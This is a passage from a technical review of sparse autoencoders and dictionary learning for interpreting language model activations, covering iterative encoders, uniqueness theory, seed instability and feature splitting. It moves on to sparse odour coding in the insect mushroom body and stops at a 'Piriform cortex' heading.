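O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When they trained encoders directly on the correct codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the basic encoder. When the methods were given the true dictionary, searching for the code on each input did best. When they also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the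 SAE. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the encoders with a hidden layer had a slightly larger advantage.

They then trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 elements. For each method, GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 latents, each based on the text that activated the latent most. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which other examples would activate the latent. The F1 score in the last column measures the accuracy of those predictions.

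| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19, ignoring values below 0.00001 | None | About 0.6 |

The more flexible encoder, which has a hidden layer, scored higher, but LCA did not. O'Neill and colleagues think their LCA was poorly tuned, so its result is weak evidence against iterative inference. The test only measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, so the hidden-layer encoder's higher score is not evidence that GPT-2 uses its latents.

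### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method, builds a code one element at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned it into an SAE encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The encoder finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution. It then repeats the process on the remainder, called the residual, for a set number of steps.

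With two of the three arrows active, the first two latents tie at 0.5. If the encoder selects the first, the residual is perpendicular to f₁, and the next step gives the second latent a value of 0.75. The third step adds 0.375 to the first latent, raising it to 0.875, and the fourth raises the second to 0.94. Both approach the correct value of 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that the encoder can return to a latent because it adds up the values from repeated selections.

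Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies in which concepts at the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", may overlap but are perpendicular to the more general concept above them, such as "animal". Once the encoder has subtracted the general concept, it can search what remains for the specific one. On artificial hierarchies, this method preserved the structure both within and between levels, and the other SAEs did not. A user can also run extra steps after training without making the reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK SAE's reconstruction often gets worse when k changes.

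### The case for a single pass

One-pass encoders need much less computation. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin reports that each matching pursuit step takes as much computation as a standard SAE's entire encoding. The steps must also run one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors. Without limits on the number of steps, training on Gemma-2-2b could take more than 100 hours, compared with about two for a similar standard SAE. With limits, it took around 24 hours.

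*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) speeds up training with a simpler way to build the dictionary. It samples activations and adds the ones that matching pursuit reconstructs poorly. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, and the paper applies the method to Llama-3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

A more fundamental argument for one-pass encoders is that the language model also seems to process activations in one pass. A neuron in an MLP computes its value in one step, much like a latent in a basic SAE. If a feature can be detected only after 100 rounds of competition, the next layer may be unable to use it. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for simple encoders to this concern but consider it too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of computation in earlier layers.

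That reply is incomplete, since how a model produces an activation does not determine how the next layer uses it. But it suggests a better reply, which is that later layers might together carry out a computation that no single layer can. An experimenter could test this by changing a feature that only an iterative method finds and checking whether later layers change in the way expected from the feature's meaning.

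*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover the active features when 100 out of a million are active at once. It takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear search and about 20,000 with a linear method. Both figures come from formulas with unknown constants, which the paper in effect sets to 1. By these estimates, a typical activation, with 4,096 dimensions, has enough for the nonlinear search but not for the linear method.

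Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that researchers need nonlinear search. The same estimates could also mean that a model whose layers read activations almost linearly cannot reliably use that many features. But a layer may need only a few features at a time, and its nonlinearity can remove small amounts of interference, so the estimates do not settle the question.

Evidence that cortical cells compete is not by itself a reason to expect an iterative encoder to match a language model better. In models of V1, competition is part of the proposed brain circuit, and experimenters can look for its effects in the cells. When researchers decompose a language model's activations, the competition happens in their encoder, and neurons in the same MLP layer do not inhibit each other. This argument is an inference from comparing the two architectures.

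### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried improving inference while keeping an existing dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced trained encoders with a version of matching pursuit and cut reconstruction error by 15–25%. But better reconstruction has not reliably made the latents more useful. Vafaii and colleagues describe experiments by Sun and colleagues in which extra search steps improved reconstruction but barely changed how well latents detected known properties of text. On another small model, Pythia-160M, iterative inference did make the latents more selective.

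A poor dictionary may explain these small gains. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data and tested them on new combinations of familiar features. When a search used the true dictionary, a simple classifier could identify a chosen feature from the resulting codes with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features. The same search using an SAE's dictionary did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of that dictionary's directions were wrong. This is compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that search helped most with the true dictionary.

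Learning the dictionary through iterative search does not always solve the problem either. With 100 features and 1,000 training examples, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' iterative version recovered the features almost perfectly, while SAEs did worse no matter how much data they were trained on. With 10,000 features, the iterative version's score fell to about 0.3. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Those tasks did not test new combinations of features.

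Chanin's matching pursuit SAEs gave a less favourable result on the same model. They reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents, but were worse at detecting known properties. They also had more feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates in its place. Chanin suggests that the more flexible encoder made it easier to lower the error without learning better features. Chanin calls the comparison "not a rigorous analysis", but it is still a reason not to judge inference by reconstruction alone.

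The strongest results for iterative inference so far come from BeFOND, a method by Vafaii, Olshausen and colleagues that estimates the probability that each feature is present. As in LCA, active units inhibit others with overlapping directions. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned, so that a feature's direction does not improve more slowly just because the feature is rare. On artificial data, removing the interactions between units made the learned dictionary less accurate, especially when features overlapped more.

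Vafaii and colleagues then trained several methods on 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations, with up to 524,288 latents. At the largest size, classifiers using one latent per task averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 tasks with BeFOND and 77.4% with the best one-pass SAE in the comparison. The differences were smaller with five latents per task. BeFOND's advantage was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best one-pass SAE scored 0.748.

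It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from better inference, because BeFOND also uses a different learning rule. Iteration alone was not enough, since another iterative method in the same comparison, trained with a standard optimiser, scored below the one-pass SAEs on both the single-latent tasks (75.1%) and RAVEL (0.685).

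## When a learned dictionary matches the true features

A careful search for the code helps most when it uses the true dictionary. Nobody has that dictionary for a language model, so researchers must learn one from activations. The third premise behind SAEs is that optimising reconstruction and sparsity leads to the true dictionary. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this is possible, starting with the easier problem of finding the code when the dictionary is given.

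### Finding the code for a given dictionary

The more a dictionary's elements overlap, the harder it is to tell which of them are active. If every element has length 1, the overlap between two elements is the absolute value of their dot product. The largest overlap in the dictionary is its mutual coherence, μ, which is 0 if all the elements are perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie along the same line. In 2003, Donoho and Elad proved that a code with k active elements is the sparsest possible code for its input, and that minimising an L1 penalty over all exact codes finds it, if

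k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

No other code can be as sparse. If two different codes with k active elements gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k elements that sums to zero. The element with the largest weight would have to be canceled by the others, of which there are at most 2k − 1. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (2k − 1)μ would have to be at least 1, which the condition on k rules out.

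The three arrows 120 degrees apart have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee holds only when one feature is active. When two are active, the code can be ambiguous. The sum f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, so a negative weight on one arrow can give the same activation as positive weights on the other two. SAEs avoid this particular confusion because their latents cannot be negative.

Suppose a language model has a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The coherence μ of n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), the Welch bound. Here the bound is about 0.0156, so 1/μ is at most about 64 and the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet used roughly 300 latents per token.

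The limit is so low because the proof covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as μ and none of them cancel. In most random dictionaries, the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. Compressed sensing theory then guarantees recovery, with high probability, if d is at least C k ln(n/k), where C is a constant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this formula with C set to 1 to estimate that 100 active features out of a million need 920 dimensions. For the same number of total features, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 545 active features if C is 1, or about 250 if C is 2. A language model could be within these limits, but its feature directions are unlikely to be random, and related features may overlap much more than random directions do.

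### When the data determine the dictionary

If the dictionary is unknown too, no method can recover the order of its elements or their scale, since doubling an element and halving its weights leaves every activation unchanged. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the data can determine everything else. One version of their result has four conditions:

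- Every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the n true elements.
- No two different codes with at most k active elements give the same activation. This is the spark condition.
- The data include k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k elements.
- The learned dictionary also has n elements, and it reconstructs every activation exactly with at most k of them.

Any algorithm that achieves the exact reconstruction in the last condition has then found the true dictionary, however it works.

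For example, if each input has two active features, activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet along a line in the direction of feature 1. Another dictionary that represents the same data with two elements at a time must use the same planes, so its elements lie along the same lines.

Almost every dictionary meets the spark condition if d is at least 2k. The condition on combinations is much harder to meet. With 100 features and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, so the theorem requires about 450 million examples. With a million features and 100 active, there are about 10^442 combinations, and no dataset could include them all. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments suggest much less data is enough in practice.

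In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) relaxed several of these conditions. They allowed noise and proved that the error in the learned dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. They also showed that the data need not include every combination, as long as each feature is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid and each row and each column is a combination, every feature is the only one that its row and column share, so 20 combinations can replace about 17 trillion. The proof still requires an enormous number of examples of each combination, although a small fraction of that number was usually enough in simulations of small cases.

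Their theorem also covers learned dictionaries that are somewhat too large. In the grid example, a dictionary with 110 elements would contain at least 90 of the 100 true ones, but the guarantee disappears at 200 elements. A dictionary with too few elements cannot fit the data closely, so the theorem does not cover it. This is a serious gap for SAEs, which probably have fewer latents than a language model has features.

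Both papers give sufficient conditions, so a dictionary could still be unique when one of those conditions fails. Neither paper proves that training will find the unique dictionary. We also know of no practical, general way to check the spark condition for large dictionaries.

Hillar and Sommer came to the problem from neuroscience. Only a small share of the cells in one brain area send fibres to another, so the receiving area gets a compressed version of the sender's activity. If that activity is sparse, the receiving area could in principle recover the original code by learning a dictionary from the compressed signals alone. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with patches of natural images compressed to half their dimensions by random mixing. The learned dictionary elements looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches revealed the familiar Gabor-like patterns. A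 dictionary can therefore produce the right code even if its elements look meaningless.

### Applying the theory to SAEs

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that researchers can recover the features of a trained network. They rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which shows that a network trained to classify its inputs perfectly can represent the variables behind those inputs up to a linear transformation. If those variables are sparse, compressed sensing theory gives the conditions under which a search can recover them. Since nobody has a list of the true variables, Klindt and colleagues propose judging the recovered features by how easy they are to interpret, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture.

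An experiment with a vision model illustrates the linear part. The sum of the model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball was close to its vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline. The pixels of the images showed no such effect.

The argument has two gaps. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, but in superposition there are fewer dimensions than variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Interpretability is also uncertain evidence that a dictionary has found the true features. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 comparison in which Murphy and colleagues applied nonnegative sparse coding and a dense method to word vectors. Sparse coding raised the score on a test of interpretability from 46% to 92%, but the two methods were about equally good at predicting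 people's behaviour and brain scans.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They analyse an approximate version of the SAE objective for features so rare that they almost never occur together, and find solutions with no reconstruction error that recover none of the true features. Such a solution is easy to construct if nothing limits the number of active latents. An SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly by using two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values. These solutions do not contradict the uniqueness theorems, because the theorems allow only k active elements per input.

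Training can also stop at a poor solution. Tang, Saini and colleagues' smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent is active for both features and always outputs their average, while the other is dead. Changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the error. They prove that such spurious minima are common, with one for every way an encoder can group features, as long as at least one latent responds to several features. Resetting dead latents can help training escape these minima, and it lowered the final loss in an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B.

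Their test on artificial data met most of the theoretical assumptions. The data had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features present at a time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. When the researchers tied some latents to known features during training, a technique they call feature anchoring, recovery of the remaining features rose to 88%.

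Basic and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of the true features. Their average best matches were 0.21 and 0.24 respectively, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. This is hard to reconcile with Conjecture's experiment, in which a basic SAE recovered almost all the true features. Part of the failure could be due to how Tang, Saini and colleagues measured recovery. They compared the true features with the encoder's directions, which can differ from the true features even when the decoder's directions match them. Poor tuning could also explain part of the failure.

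### Different seeds, different latents

Researchers can test whether the dictionary is unique for a real language model without knowing the model's true features. They train several SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and compare their latents. If the data determined the dictionary and training found it, the SAEs would have the same latents in a different order.

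Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This standard is fairly loose, since it allows directions 45 degrees apart, but only 42% of the latents met it. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

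The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many were not noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the others.

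Barez and colleagues report similar results across the field, where often fewer than half of the features stay the same between seeds. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, and rare or context-specific ones vary.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between the SAEs to the many local minima of the SAE objective. Klindt and colleagues suggest that weak one-pass encoders contribute. In both explanations, the SAE fails to reach the exact sparse reconstruction that the uniqueness theorems assume. Consistent with this, longer training made the SAEs more alike.

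Another possible cause is that some features do not meet the spark condition. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. With every seed, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly but not the 20. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so several sparse codes can give the same activation, and training may settle on different directions in the plane with each seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise related findings on language models: the latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. In such cases, the subspace may be real even though the individual latents are arbitrary.

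Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on different numbers of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference SAE. With 50 million, 29% did. They prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge on the same latents as the amount of data grows, but the proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that this solution is unique.

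Agreement between training seeds would not prove that the latents are correct. Paulo and Belrose found that basic SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. An objective that rewards the wrong directions could produce the same wrong latents with every seed, which may happen when an SAE's L0 is too low.

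### Feature splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes what it contains. In the vision models, dictionaries of modest size consisted mostly of Gabor-like elements. Olshausen reported in 2013 that new shapes appeared as the number of elements approached ten times the number of input dimensions, and that the larger dictionaries could describe images with a lower L1 penalty. Nobody knows the true elements of natural images, so it is unclear whether the new shapes were true elements that the smaller dictionaries had missed or combinations of elements that became worth storing separately.

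In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that where a smaller SAE trained on a language model had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, a larger SAE had separate latents for its digits, its letters and ordinary text encoded in base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that some of the new latents in larger SAEs capture information that the smaller SAE missed, while others are finer versions of latents it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many of those directions were combinations. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

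Feature absorption is a related failure within a single SAE. Chanin and colleagues named it in 2024, in a study of latents for the first letters of words. A latent might be active for most words that start with S but not for "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Absorption was more common in Chanin's matching pursuit SAEs.

Both failures lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular features of length 1, and "labrador" never occurs without "dog". When a text mentions a labrador, both features are present at strength 1, so the true code has two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, with a value of √2, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. The "dog" latent can then activate only for other dogs. A one-pass encoder can do this easily if its weights for the "dog" latent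 are the "dog" direction minus the "labrador" direction, which gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors. If the dictionary has enough latents for every breed, the general "dog" latent may disappear, which is feature splitting.

Hierarchies like this violate Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on combinations. Every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so "labrador" is never the only feature those combinations share, and the data cannot separate it from "dog". More text would not help, because any text about a labrador is also about a dog.

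In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. An optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents in a basic SAE on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke the theorem's condition. When the same SAE processed French text or computer code, some pairs broke it. The latents therefore reflected how features occurred together in the SAE's training text. Dorrell also shows that, with unlimited latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, so this objective sets no limit on splitting.

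### Whether larger dictionaries recover lost features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising their total size. They assume that a language model's vectors are exact sums of at most K features, which occur in every combination and with freely varying strengths. They prove that no exact dictionary of any size can then use fewer than K active elements, and that a smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

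The crucial difference from the labrador example is that the strengths vary. If "dog" and "labrador" always have equal strengths, their sum points in a fixed direction, and one latent can represent it. If their strengths vary independently, the sums fill a region of a plane, and no finite set of latents, used one at a time, can represent them all exactly.

Peng and colleagues also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small, a case that Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem doesn't cover. Such a dictionary should still recover the most common features, as long as K is right and no feature always accompanies another. It should recover a feature if that feature occurs often enough compared with all the features that do not fit in the dictionary. Peng and colleagues extend this result to hierarchies in a second theorem, and predict that a sufficiently large SAE will have latents for both a parent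 feature and its children.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis. These figures are higher than many from the seed experiments, but Peng and colleagues required similarity only between decoder directions and did not test activations from inside a language model.

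One of their examples is the latent that best detects words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words that activated this latent for each two-letter beginning.

| Latents in the SAE | Active per text (k) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent. In the largest SAE, the general latent reappeared and the specific ones remained. But the largest SAE could also use four times as many latents per text. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use the same number, the general latent no longer disappeared, so allowing too few latents per text may have caused much of the splitting.

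Their largest SAE for one of the models contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, including pairs among "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". Dorrell's theorem rules out such pairs in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty. The difference probably arises because an L1 penalty adds to the loss every time the parent latent is active, whereas a TopK SAE with a large enough k can keep both parent and child active. Whether a dictionary includes a parent feature can therefore depend on the training objective, even if the model represents the feature in the same way.

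### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to keep general features without relying on a very large dictionary. The SAE's first latents form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

In the labrador example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "dog" but not "labrador". If the "dog" latent is inactive for labradors, the small dictionary leaves the whole activation unexplained, and the squared error is 2 rather than 1. This difference in error can outweigh the gain in sparsity from absorption. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction.

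The smallest dictionary still has fewer latents than the data has features. Its "dog" latent can reduce the error further by shifting towards "labrador", much as latents in an SAE with too low an L0 take on parts of other features. Tang, Saini and colleagues found mixed evidence on Matryoshka SAEs. On artificial data, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 84% of the features, about the same as a TopK SAE. On image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the best match between its latents and each image class's mean embedding averaged 0.68, compared with 0.52 for TopK. Those class means are only a proxy for the model's true features.

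### What a non-unique dictionary is good for

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the model's features. Ghosh and colleagues' results support the claim that the decomposition is useful. Their SAEs trained on 5 million activations had almost no latents that closely matched those of the reference SAE, yet they were about as good at detecting known properties of text with a single latent. They also performed close to the reference on a test of whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected.

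In a loose parallel, Yoshida and Ohki found that different sets of cells in mouse V1 can represent the same image. If someone wants to detect a particular property, it may not matter which description an SAE has learned, as long as one of its latents tracks that property reliably.

Uniqueness matters much more for claims about the dictionary as a whole. A researcher who counts a model's features, or compares two models latent by latent, may be measuring the effects of the SAE's random seed, dictionary size and sparsity penalty. Claims that a feature is absent are especially risky. A model may represent deception even if an SAE has no latent for it, because the training run may have missed that direction or spread deception over several more specific latents.

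Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds, and note that combining several SAEs gives more robust results but takes more compute. Combining them also makes a missed feature less likely. But Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

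## Smell: sparse codes from random wiring

In the sparse coding models of V1, dictionary elements resemble parts of natural images because learning fits them to those images. The insect sense of smell produces a sparse code with far less fitting. A few dozen input channels connect, largely at random, to a much larger set of cells, and a high threshold and strong inhibition keep most of those cells silent. The code is also selective and overcomplete, but its units need not correspond to anything in the world.

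### From 50 channels to 2,000 cells

A fruit fly's olfactory neurons send signals to 51 small clusters called glomeruli. Neurons with the same type of receptor connect to the same glomerulus, so the fly has about 50 input channels. Projection neurons carry the signals from the glomeruli to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. As Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) describe in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, each Kenyon cell receives input from six to eight projection neurons on average. More than half of these must be active together to make it fire.

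On each side of the brain, a single inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, extends through the whole mushroom body. Kenyon cells excite it and it inhibits them, so it suppresses them more as their activity rises. The fly's memories of odours form mainly where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons. If an odour coincides with a shock, dopamine changes the connections of the Kenyon cells active at that moment. When the same cells fire again, the fly avoids the odour.

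In *Oscillations and sparsening of odor representations in the mushroom body*, Perez-Orive, Mazor and colleagues (2002) measured how the code changes along this pathway in locusts, which have about 830 projection neurons and 50,000 Kenyon cells. They recorded responses to up to 17 odours. On average, a projection neuron responded to 64% of the odours and a Kenyon cell to 11%. More than half of the 74 Kenyon cells tested responded to none of the odours. Over three seconds, responding projection neurons fired about 20 impulses, compared with about two for responding Kenyon cells.

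Kenyon cells are selective partly because of timing. In locusts, the projection neurons' activity rises and falls 20 to 30 times a second, and inhibition reaches the Kenyon cells about half a cycle after the excitation. A Kenyon cell therefore has only a brief period in each cycle to add up its inputs, and it fires only if several arrive together. When Perez-Orive and colleagues used a drug to block inhibition in the mushroom body, Kenyon cells responded to more odours, and some that had responded to none began to respond.

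### How random is the wiring?

In 2013, Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells in fruit flies. Some glomeruli supplied more connections than others, but knowing one of a cell's inputs did not help predict the rest. If a Kenyon cell takes seven inputs from different glomeruli, there are about 116 million possible combinations, and each fly has only about 2,000 Kenyon cells. A Kenyon cell in one fly is therefore unlikely to have an exact counterpart in another.

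Responses at the next stage are more consistent across flies. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* that output neurons respond similarly from fly to fly, even without learning. Each output neuron combines signals from many Kenyon cells, so differences between individual cells matter less.

Flies can also learn from activity patterns that no odour produced. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) artificially activated arbitrary sets of projection neurons, and flies learned to treat the resulting patterns as cues. The mushroom body can therefore attach a memory to a pattern even if it doesn't represent anything.

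More recent work has found some order in the wiring. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, mapped the connections with electron microscopy and found that channels responding mainly to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. In their simulations, this convergence made odours harder to tell apart than random wiring did, except when all the signals came through those channels. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* reports that the similarities between odours in the mushroom body are consistent across flies and differ from those expected in a randomly connected network. These similarities match how often odours share natural sources better than they match chemical similarity.

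The population's activity therefore reflects something about the fly's environment, and calling the wiring random is a simplification. But this organisation is in how whole patterns of activity relate to each other, and it does not give individual Kenyon cells meanings that a person could name.

### How a threshold separates similar odours

A small calculation shows why this arrangement is useful even if the wiring is completely random. Suppose each odour activates half of the input channels, and two similar odours, A and B, share 80% of their active channels. Each Kenyon cell has seven randomly chosen inputs, which we treat as independent.

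| Active inputs needed to fire | Kenyon cells active for A | Share of A's cells that also respond to B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 7 | 50% | 72% |
| At least 6 of 7 | 6% | 37% |
| All 7 | 0.8% | 21% |

Raising the threshold from four inputs to six roughly halves the overlap between the Kenyon cells that respond to A and those that respond to B, even though the odours still share 80% of their input channels. Most of the cells that A activates at the higher threshold do not respond to B, so a fly that learns to avoid A need not avoid B as strongly. This separation requires no prior learning about either odour. The large number of Kenyon cells also matters, because 6% of 2,000 is about 120 cells, while 6% of 50 is only three.

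A fixed threshold works poorly when odours differ in strength. With a threshold of six inputs, an odour that activates 30% of the channels would activate only 0.4% of the Kenyon cells, and one that activates 70% of the channels would activate 33%. Inhibition that grows with total activity can keep the share of active Kenyon cells more similar across odours.

Expansion also makes combinations easier to learn. Suppose odours A and B each predict a shock but their mixture does not. An output neuron that adds a positive signal for A to one for B will wrongly respond most strongly to the mixture. If some cells fire only when both odours are present, their connections can cancel that response. Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020) gave flies this problem in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*. After one round of training, the flies preferred the single odours, which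 had been paired with shocks, to the harmless mixture. After five rounds, they preferred the mixture. Given a choice between the mixture and a new odour, they still avoided the mixture, though less than after one round. They therefore seemed to treat it as neither the sum of its parts nor something completely new.

Random wiring can produce selective cells elsewhere too. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* (Pehlevan and Sompolinsky, 2014) models a network in sensory cortex whose cells receive random combinations of inputs that differ only slightly between stimuli. Strong connections amplify those differences, while inhibition cancels the average input common to all stimuli. The cells become highly selective, and few respond to any one stimulus. The inputs were already selective, so random wiring did not create all of the selectivity.

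### Removing the inhibition

In *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested whether sparse activity helps flies learn. They gave the APL neuron a gene that stops it from releasing its chemical signal when the fly is warm. With APL blocked, more Kenyon cells responded to most odours, and the patterns for different odours became more alike.

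The genetic method affected neither, one or both of a fly's two APL neurons at random. Lin and colleagues therefore tested 694 flies individually and dissected each one afterwards to see which neurons had the gene. During training, the flies received shocks while smelling a 4:1 mixture of two fruity chemicals. They then chose between that mixture and either a 1:4 mixture of the same chemicals or a very different odour, δ-decalactone.

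At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse than control flies at telling the two mixtures apart. They did as well as the controls when the alternative was δ-decalactone, so they could still learn from shocks. At 21 °C, when the gene does not block the neurons, the two groups performed equally well on both tasks, so the deficit depended on blocking APL.

Lin and colleagues chose δ-decalactone partly because it activates few receptors, and its pattern in the Kenyon cells stayed sparse even without APL. They concluded that sparseness matters only insofar as it makes patterns less alike. They could not rule out some other effect of blocking APL, because that would have required activating sets of Kenyon cells with chosen sizes and overlaps, which was not possible at the time. But their interpretation is the most plausible one, because APL connects only to the mushroom body and blocking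 it impaired learning only where the codes had become more alike.

A milder intervention, reducing APL's production of its inhibitory chemical, GABA, slightly increased Kenyon cell activity without making it less sparse. Earlier studies had found that this reduction can improve learning, so more activity was not harmful in itself.

Lin and colleagues inferred that APL pools signals from all the Kenyon cells and inhibits them all, but later work found that much of its action is local. Amin, Apostolopoulou and colleagues (*Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*, 2020) stimulated one end of APL and detected no activity at the other. From their measurements and a wiring map, they predicted that a Kenyon cell inhibits itself through APL more than it inhibits any other individual cell. Prisco and colleagues found that APL also evens out differences in input strength near the Kenyon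 cells' dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs. One odour activated the projection neurons more strongly than another, but the responses in the dendrites were about equal. These results change the account of how APL works but still support its role in keeping activity sparse.

### Piriform cortex

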